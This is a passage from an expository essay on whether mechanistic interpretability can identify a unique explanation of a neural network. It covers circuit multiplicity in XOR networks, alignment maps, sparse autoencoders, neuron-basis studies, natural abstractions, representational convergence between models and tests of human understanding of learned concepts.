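We could read $h_1$ as "at least one input is 1", counting 1 and 2 as "yes", and $h_2$ as "both inputs are 1", counting only 1.5 as "yes". On this reading, the network outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 but not both. We could also swap the two meanings, reading $h_1$ as "both inputs are 1", with only 2 as "yes", and $h_2$ as "at least one input is 1", with any positive value as "yes". Both readings fit every activation the network produces.

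We can test whether $h_1$ means "at least one" or "both" by swapping its value. Suppose we run the network with one input equal to 1, but replace $h_1$ with 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output becomes $3 \times 2 - 4 \times 0.5 = 4$, which we can count as a 1. The output should stay 1 if $h_1$ means "at least one" and drop to 0 if it means "both", so this result supports "at least one". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and a proposed algorithm give the same output.

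Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these always leave a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that compute XOR perfectly on their own. These had 45,543 consistent readings of their neurons as logic gates, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They then picked two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for neurons that match the intermediate steps under every swap. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm, so interventions didn't identify the algorithm or its location.

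These figures exclude trivial variants that swap 0 and 1. If anything, they are too low, because the circuit search ignored readings in which several neurons jointly represent one gate.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks of different sizes, trained on various logic gates.

| Search | Median number of explanations, 2 neurons per layer | Median number, 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
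| Circuits first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithms first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In networks trained on several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to four, and then stopped changing significantly.

It is unclear what this implies for a large language model, which has far more neurons but also performs far more tasks. XOR on two inputs has only four cases, and each additional case could rule out a wrong interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. But those layers were only three neurons wide, and the researchers could not search the rest of the network. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why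 it would.

### Is one of them the true mechanism?

A realist will answer that the network computes its output in only one way, however many explanations fit its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, namely the steps by which it gets from input to output. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts closely match the model's activations at each layer, so predicting the right output isn't enough.

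This criticism of the 85 circuits is fair, because Méloux and colleagues tested each one with the rest of the network removed. That shows what a circuit can do alone, but not what it contributes to the network. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, because they passed their tests inside the intact network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that a realist needs identifiability more than anyone, since believing in one true algorithm doesn't help them find it. A complete list of activations would be perfectly faithful, but nobody would understand it. Anyone who summarises the list in terms of gates or concepts has to choose which differences to ignore. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and say that the best explanation depends on its audience's existing concepts and goals, and that no method can avoid bringing in human theory.

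Scientists in other fields use simplicity to choose between explanations, but it can't always single out one explanation of how a model works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this sort, known as explanatory virtues. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle the choice, because selecting for simplicity or sparsity still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a completely different account. Simplicity also doesn't help when two explanations are symmetric. In the model with two neurons that detect harmful requests, each neuron gives an equally small circuit, so a rule that treats the two alike provides no basis for choosing between them.

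That tie is harmless to someone who only wants to name the neurons, since both would get the same name. Some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found is about location, which people can often tolerate. The rest is about whether a neuron means "both" or "at least one", and choosing the wrong meaning leads to wrong predictions.

### How flexible can the translation be?

So far each concept has had its own neurons. But a network may spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers often look for an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into a new set of variables. They swap some of those variables between two inputs, convert the variables back into activations and run the rest of the network. If the output is what the algorithm predicts, they count the algorithm as matching the network. Most studies allow only linear maps, though the definition of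 a match doesn't require linearity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task matches any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
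- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof relies on each layer still containing everything about the input, so a flexible enough map can compute any intermediate step of any algorithm from that layer. The third assumption guarantees that some activations produce the required output, and after a swap the map can convert the result into those activations. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

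Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a small network receives four vectors and decides whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, so a researcher might conclude that the relevant information is easiest to find in earlier layers. With flexible maps, the difference between layers vanished. The flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

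The other main task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained language models of every size. It also matched fully trained small models that never learn the task, though less accurately.

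Much of what it means to say that a network "implements" an algorithm therefore depends on how the map is restricted. In the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model improved, as one would hope if the match were real. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear maps, but say they can't justify that formally. Linear maps, too, sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did.

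Testing on new cases helps to some extent. When the names in the test sentences hadn't appeared in training, the flexible map failed, as expected if it had memorised facts about particular names. But the maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this failure.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

A sparse autoencoder restricts the map by making its features linear directions and allowing only a few to be active at once. If these restrictions were enough to identify a model's concepts, repeated runs should find the same ones.

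In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an open language model, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder learned about 131,000 features, but only 30% were shared between seeds. An older type of autoencoder was more stable than the type most researchers preferred. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of what the model uses. Later that year Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued that the instability comes partly from design choices. With suitable ones, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different runs, where 1 is a perfect match.

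Stable features could still be the wrong ones. Suppose a layer's activations are (1, 1) for a red car, (1, 0) for a red bicycle and (0, 1) for a white car. A dictionary with the directions "red" and "car" needs two features of strength 1 to describe the red car, so the sparsity penalty is 2. If the dictionary also has a direction of length 1 for "red car", it needs only that feature, at strength 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41. Training will favour this solution whatever the seed. The feature that looks like "red" will then be inactive for red cars, and anyone who trusts its name will be wrong about them.

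Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, checked features against concepts they chose themselves. They generated about 380,000 sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, ran them through two small language models, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. The features looked good by the usual measures. Most corresponded to only one concept, though capturing a concept fully generally took about ten features.

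They then steered the model with the single best feature for each value of a concept, such as "science" or "past tense", and used probes on the last layer to see what changed. Selectivity is the size of the intended effect divided by the combined size of the effects on all the other concepts. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder. The denominator combines seven to nine side effects, so a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended effect at the low end of that range and about a seventh as large at the high end.

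Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features don't explain the problem. The strength of the steering may explain part of it, since Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its highest recorded activation. They also cite evidence that the features responding to a concept in the input are mostly different from those controlling it in the output. If so, the same feature would get different names under the information principle and the use principle that Chalmers describes.

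### Back to single neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. He attributes the worst cases of mixed concepts in InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak tools. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of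 the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He presents all this as a working hypothesis.

If he is right, it matters for identifiability, because a network's neurons don't depend on anyone's choice of dictionary or seed, and we can't mix them without changing the computation. Many networks replace negative values with zero, one neuron at a time, so two neurons that receive 1 and −1 output 1 and 0. If we first mix the inputs into their sum, 0, and their difference, 2, replacing negatives with zero changes nothing, and unmixing gives 1 and −1 again. The network's computation therefore distinguishes its individual neurons from mixtures of them, but doesn't single out particular directions in the layer just before the output.

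In an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons contribute to its output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a model's answer to a factual question usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact.

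One of their neurons adds the name "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates this neuron didn't mention "John". The two kinds of input seem unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. The label "the name John" helps someone predict the next word, but misleads anyone who thinks it refers to a person. Similarly, the V shape makes sense of a neuron that had seemed incoherent, but only to people who can learn to see that shape in both cat faces and car fronts.

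Some researchers doubt the new picture. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by colleagues of Cammarata, offers more evidence for it. The paper describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. When all but the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of each layer were removed from one model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

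inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grow. The number of neurons rises, however, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Each neuron might have a clear meaning, and a person could still be unable to follow how thousands of them produce one word.

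### Is usefulness enough?

A pragmatist may argue that if an explanation helps people predict and control a model, it hardly matters whether a rival explanation would do so equally well. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give this view some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons they selected usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword or similarity search. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped to show that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead.

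Joshi and colleagues reply that passing a test on one task is informative about a second task only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the second. A pragmatist who cares about new situations therefore still needs some identifiability, though perhaps only enough to rule out the failures that matter.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Standard methods found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A probe on the model's activations predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance, although the model had learned nothing about sentiment. Such a probe might be useful, but it would be a mistake to say it had found the model's concept of sentiment.

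As a safeguard, the paper recommends rerunning the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network. Twenty copies are enough for a conventional significance test, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or just under 0.05. This protects against finding an explanation where there is nothing to explain, but it doesn't help choose between several explanations when there is. To choose between them, the paper recommends more varied interventions if the network has redundant pathways, and a narrower class of permitted explanations if the evidence is only predictive.

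Some practical purposes require a unique or nearly unique answer. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would give the same account if both used circuits. Using GPT-2 small and the task of completing sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, he ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and he used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about how the model works.

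Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that a large circuit in the early layers caused the behaviour. The second most common (28.5%) was that a small circuit in the late layers caused it. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in the size of the circuits. Mahale compared them with random circuits of the same sizes.

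| Pairs compared | Statements differ, discovered circuits | Statements differ, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Only pairs of equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |

Discovered circuits agree more often than random circuits of the same size, so they carry information about the model. Across all pairs, random circuits agree more often, but only because the very large ones touch every part of the model and so all lead to the same statement.

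A realist could object that many of these circuits were never good explanations. A third of them had only ten connections, and circuits that small chose the right name about 51% of the time, little better than chance. The study also covers only one small model and one task. But researchers had used these settings in earlier work, and fixing the most influential one, the measure of a circuit's quality, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. A chess player can learn a new idea from a model's features even if other analysts would find different ones, but a regulator who receives one of these statements has to know whether another analyst would have filed the opposite.

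## Do people and machines arrive at the same concepts?

How a reader understands a description of a network depends on the reader's concepts. So far, the evidence about those concepts has come from people labelling pictures, choosing examples or naming features. We wouldn't need this evidence if learning from the same world gave people and machines the same concepts, because researchers could then work out which concepts any good learner would have and assume that people have them too.

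The way children learn words is a good reason to take this idea seriously. There are $2^{100}$ ways to divide 100 objects into those that a word applies to and those that it doesn't. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so a learner with no preferences would have to hear about all 100 objects. Babies need only a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) conclude in *Natural Latents* that babies must rule out nearly all possible meanings before they hear the word. If the structure of the world makes this possible, a machine that learns from the same world may arrive at the same short list of meanings. But if babies rely on a human bias, such as assuming that words refer to whole objects, a machine may not share it.

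### Natural abstractions

A tank of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone predicting how it will warm the room needs to know little more than its temperature. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes that, for most systems, only a small summary of the system matters far away from it. According to the hypothesis, these summaries are the high-level concepts that people typically use. Unlike Lewis's theory of natural properties, the hypothesis makes a prediction about learners, namely that a wide variety of them will find roughly the same summaries.

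*Natural Abstractions*, a review of this research, separates the prediction from one mathematical description, in which natural abstractions are redundant information. The prediction could be true even if that description is wrong.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the observations with hidden variables, called latents. Suppose that Alice is a person and Bob is a machine. The theorem uses three conditions:

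- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Each agent's latents account for everything that the two parts have in common. Once we know the latents $\Lambda$, the parts are independent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. This is called mediation.
- Alice's latent can be worked out from either part alone, so $\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. This is called redundancy.

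A latent that meets both the mediation and redundancy conditions is a natural latent. The theorem states that, given the first two conditions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latents, whatever his are, if and only if hers is natural.

For example, suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the left and right halves of a photograph of a car. The car is red or blue, and each half may show a scratch. The scratches are independent of each other and of the colour.

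| Alice's latent | Are the halves independent once we know it? | Does each half reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The car's colour | Yes | Yes |
| The colour and whether the left half has a scratch | Yes | No |
| Whether the left half has a scratch | No | No |

Only the colour is a natural latent, and Bob's latents must determine it. If they sometimes left the colour open, we could still learn the colour of the right half from the left half, even after we knew his latents. The halves would then not be independent given his latents, which contradicts mediation.

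The left-hand scratch has no such guarantee. Bob could use the whole right half of the photograph as his latent, because the two halves are independent once we know everything about one of them. That latent contains no information about a scratch on the left.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, but Wentworth and Lorell prove that small violations lead to small errors. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The two answers are nearly always the same. For someone who knows the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first answer is only 0.058 bits. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that answer.

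If a person's concept is a natural latent, then any machine that meets the theorem's conditions must have the information needed to express it, even if the machine's developers know nothing about that person. But the information may not be in a form that anyone can name. Under the theorem, the concept is a function of all the machine's latents together, so a machine could store "red" and "car" as the mixtures $r + c$ and $r - c$. Two latents are also equivalent if each determines the other, so a feature that represents circle sizes in a shuffled order would count as equivalent to size.

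The theorem's conditions are also demanding. A colour-blind person and a colour camera don't make the same predictions about a photograph, and a machine that predicts much better than people will sometimes predict differently from them. The theorem also doesn't show that people's concepts are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer intuitive reasons to expect many learners to use natural latents where they exist. One is that a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for what two parts of the world share, so a learner with limited capacity has a reason to use it.

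### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks become larger and learn from more data and tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. One reason is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

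To test this, they took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and checked whether the two kinds of model put the same items close together. If $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in one model and $N'_k(i)$ is the set in the other, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k(i) \cap N'_k(i)|}{k}.$$

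For example, if a vision model and a language model have two of their ten nearest neighbours in common for a picture of a bridge, that picture's score is 0.2. Better language models tended to score higher, but the scores only reached about 0.16. A perfect match would score 1, and chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means that the models are strongly similar with some noise, or that they match poorly.

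They also describe an idealised world in which convergence is certain. The world is a series of events, and each event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, it learns vectors that satisfy

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}.$$

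If two events each have a 10% probability and occur together with a 5% probability, the logarithm is $\log 5$, about 1.6. These probabilities are the same whether we record the events as pictures or as sentences, so both networks learn the same products.

But rotating all of a network's vectors together doesn't change the inner products between them. Even if two networks converged perfectly by this measure, a direction that means "size" in one could be a mixture of size and brightness in the other. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves convergence for a family of self-supervised models under idealised conditions, but it doesn't determine the directions either. It shows that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to one rotation each, if their training pairs relate the same states of the world and the best solution is unique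 up to rotation.

Machines could converge with each other without converging with people, so Huh and colleagues also compared machines with human perception. They found that language models arrange the names of 20 colours in a structure similar to that of human colour perception. They got roughly the same structure by counting how often colours appear close together in photographs. To match the words to colours, however, they used data from 51 people who had named the colours on a chart.

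People also influence the training data by deciding what to photograph and write about, so a model may learn human concepts because it learns from human choices. This helps anyone who wants features they can name, but it makes these models a poor test of whether the world alone would lead a model to the same concepts. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people.

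### How much do the models share?

Similarity scores can rise even when models are not becoming more similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. Representations with more dimensions have more chance correlations, and deeper models have more layers to compare, so the best match between two layers tends to be better by luck. The researchers corrected for both by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, repeating the analysis, and counting only the similarity above what shuffled data could produce.

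This correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. CKA is a score that uses the similarities between all pairs of items. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall geometry.

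In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think that this distinction is drawn in the wrong place. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counted how many links two models had in common. This measure, which covers the whole collection, also tended to rise with ability after the same correction. When they required the lengths of the shared links to match as well, the similarity and the trend both weakened. In their view, models are becoming more alike in which items they relate, both locally and globally, but much less so in how far apart they place them.

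In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that 1,024 pictures are too few to test for a detailed match. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be any other car, because nothing more similar is available. In a collection of millions, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car in another pose.

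When researchers increased the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between an item's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and in a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62, so the larger collection can't fully explain the drop. However, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable when the researchers let the neighbourhoods grow to 1% of the collection. This suggests that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

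Longer captions increased the similarity between language and vision models, but only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing details in the captions don't seem to explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer became more similar to vision models as they improved on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

These results are encouraging for naming a feature "car", but much less so for finer distinctions. Experts such as pathologists often need a model to draw the same fine distinctions they do, and sharing broad categories with a model gives them little reason to expect that it will.

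We also couldn't tell from a high score what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a feature is active for cats and for the fronts of some cars, it might represent cats and sometimes activate wrongly, or it might represent "cat or car front". Two models that both have this feature will match perfectly whichever interpretation is right.

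### Translating without a dictionary

If two models arrange texts in the same way, it should be possible to translate one model's representations into the other's without being told which vectors belong to the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn a text into a single vector, called an embedding. Their method, vec2vec, receives embeddings of one set of texts from the first model and embeddings of a different set from the second. It learns to translate in both directions, using several requirements:

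- A second network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding that is translated and then translated back should return to where it started.
- Texts that were similar before translation should still be similar afterwards.

The researchers checked whether each translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any other in a batch of 8,192. This was true for 82–100% of texts, depending on the pair of models. Comparing embeddings from different model families without translation did no better than chance.

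This is strong evidence of shared structure. If the embeddings formed a round Gaussian cloud, as the sizes and brightnesses of the circles do, every rotation would fit equally well and no method could find the right one. The clouds must therefore have an irregular shape that is similar in both models, which vec2vec can match.

The method has limits. Training was unstable, so the researchers used the best of several runs. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 92% to 1% when they used only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of a million. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair. Results were also weaker for CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text. Translations from CLIP to one model were correct for 72% of texts, but translations to two others were almost never correct.

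In principle, if we had a map of how a person arranges concepts, we might match a model's map to it by shape alone, and then apply the person's names to the model's concepts. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports a step in this direction. Researchers derived a separate embedding for each of several people from brain scans made while they looked at photographs. They could translate between two people's embeddings with a rotation, which they found without paired data. They could also predict the brain embeddings from models' features, but they used paired data for this, and the results were better when the mapping didn't have to preserve the geometry. People's brains therefore seem to share a geometry that models match less well. The method would also still need evidence about people, though from scans instead of labels.

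### The odd one out

Psychologists have a cheaper way to map people's concepts. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), participants saw photographs of three objects and chose the one least similar to the other two. The third object affects which two seem most alike. Tomatoes and milk go together if the third object is a table, because both are food, but if it is wine, people may pair the milk with the wine. By the time *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) used these judgments to test models, the collection had grown to 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 objects from 12,340 people.

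To turn the choices into a map, researchers give each object $i$ a list of non-negative numbers $x_i$, with one number for each dimension. The probability that people will pair objects $i$ and $j$, leaving out $k$, is

$$p(i, j) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}.$$

A computer adjusts the numbers to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero. Suppose that this produces two dimensions, which we might call "food" and "drink":

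| Object | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 |
| Wine | 1 | 2 |
| Table | 0 | 0 |

With the table as the third object, the formula gives a 58% chance that people will pair the tomato with the milk. If we replace the table with wine, it gives a 79% chance that they will pair the milk with the wine.

The predicted choices depend only on the products $x_i \cdot x_j$, so rotating all the lists together would not change them. But turning these axes by 45 degrees would give some objects negative values, which the method doesn't allow. The method therefore selects its axes by assuming that values are non-negative and mostly zero, because people's choices alone don't determine them.

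One of the two ways to get the same kind of data from a machine is to ask it. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) shows a model three pictures and asks which object is the odd one out. The prompt also includes an instruction to focus on the objects and ignore the background, which may make the answers more like people's.

The other way is to compute the choices from a network's activations. Mahner and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, did this for an image classifier. For each set of three pictures, they found the two with the most similar activations in the second-to-last layer and treated the third as the odd one out. They generated 20 million choices and fitted dimensions to them in the same way as for people. The network relied much more than people did on visual properties,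 such as colour and shape, and less on what the objects are. Many of the network's dimensions looked easy to interpret, but comparing them directly with the human dimensions revealed substantial differences. A person might therefore give a machine's dimension a sensible name even though it doesn't match the human concept with that name.

People don't always agree on the odd one out, so no method can predict every choice. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car, where few people would be sure. According to *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), agreement between people limits accuracy to about 68%, compared with 33% for guessing. Representations from a language model scored below this limit. An older comparison, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), found that people's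 similarity structure stayed much the same across tasks, while that of the language models of the time did not. A map based on one task may therefore give little information about how a model uses its concepts in other tasks.

Human judgement enters again when someone names the dimensions. Usually people look at the objects with the highest values on a dimension and suggest a word for what they have in common. A researcher who has fitted dimensions to both people and a machine could avoid some of this by checking which pairs of dimensions rank the 1,854 objects in the same order, then giving each matching machine dimension the name of its human counterpart. But this requires a record of people's behaviour as well as the machine's.

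### Whose concepts?

An odd-one-out map pools the choices of thousands of people, so it describes an average person. Individuals can differ from this average, as the limit of about 68% suggests, although some of the disagreement may come from people guessing when no answer seems right. One person may group a penguin with a finch because both are birds, while another may group it with a whale because both swim in the sea. Readers may therefore understand a feature named "penguin" differently from the person who named it.

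Most of these differences are probably harmless. People who disagree about whether penguins are more like finches or whales can still pick out the penguins in a set of photographs. The differences matter when an explanation depends on them, for example if a model treats one animal like another because it represents them as similar.

A defender of natural abstractions could accept all of this and still say that each person's version of "penguin" is one of a small number of natural ones. If so, a few questions might be enough to find out what a person means. But we would still have to ask them, because we can't infer from the structure of the world which version a particular person uses.

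### Concepts that people lack

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using human games. It plays much better than any person, so it may have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They searched for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the line of play it preferred from inferior lines. They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and checked whether that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To test whether a concept was new, they compared activations from AlphaZero's games with those from human games, and kept concepts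 that AlphaZero's games captured better.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of these positions, then tried new ones based on the same concepts. All four did better after studying the solutions. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice with unusual positions. But the result suggests that AlphaZero has knowledge that people lack but the best players can learn.

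The evidence from AlphaZero supports only a weak version of the idea that a shared world leads to shared concepts. AlphaZero and human players learned the same game, and people had centuries to study it. If AlphaZero's concepts are really new, the structure of chess wasn't enough to lead people to them, though it may have made them learnable once AlphaZero had found them.

The study also shows why teachability depends on the learner. Another version of AlphaZero can learn by adjusting its weights, and it already represents chess in much the same way as its teacher. A grandmaster has to work out what a few positions have in common, and an amateur might learn nothing from the same positions. The researchers could use a network to select promising concepts, but they had to test grandmasters to find out whether grandmasters could learn them.

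### New words

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for the concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose giving such concepts new words. They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, so an existing word may fit a machine's concept badly. They see interpretability as two-way communication, in which people learn some of the machine's concepts and teach it some of their own. A good new word should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

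As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls how long its answers are and another that makes its answers more varied. This shows that a new word can give people more precise control over a model. It doesn't show that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a machine, because both words express things people already wanted to say to the model. The chess study provides better evidence that people can learn such concepts.

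If a person's vocabulary can grow, a feature that has no name today may still be interpretable. The vocabulary $H$ in Marconato and colleagues' definition would change as the person learns, so a representation could become interpretable without any change to the model. Interpretability would also depend on how much time and effort the person can spend. A grandmaster may be willing to study one idea for hours, but a patient who wants to know why a model recommended an operation probably isn't.

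A new word also changes what counts as a mistake. If someone names a feature "red", the feature has to match the meaning people already give that word, and we can't learn that meaning from evidence about the model. If someone invents a word for the feature instead, the feature can determine what the word means, so evidence from the model is enough to fix its meaning. The person learning the word may still get it wrong. A player who has studied ten positions may have learned a rule that fits all ten but differs from AlphaZero's on the eleventh, just as someone who has seen only small sums may have learned quaddition instead of addition. Two players who studied the same positions may also have learned different rules, and both may believe they mean the same thing by the new word.

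## How can we test whether people understand a learned concept?

People can be sure what a feature means and still be wrong, so a good test requires them to do something that depends on understanding it. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two such tests for topic models. These models find themes in a collection of unlabelled documents and represent each theme, or topic, as a probability for every word. If the most probable words in a topic are "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting", most people would name it "art". Researchers had usually judged topic models by how well the models predicted the words in new documents, and assumed that the topics would make sense to people.

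### The word that doesn't belong

In the word-intrusion task, a person sees six words in random order and has to find the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words in a topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so it doesn't stand out just because it is rare. Most people quickly pick "apple" from "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow". With "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", they can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right. A topic's score is the share of people who find its intruder.

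One topic from a collection of newspaper articles contained the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". In the task, 87.5% of people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had given it a high probability in this topic. Someone who had named the list "politics" might have missed the mismatch.

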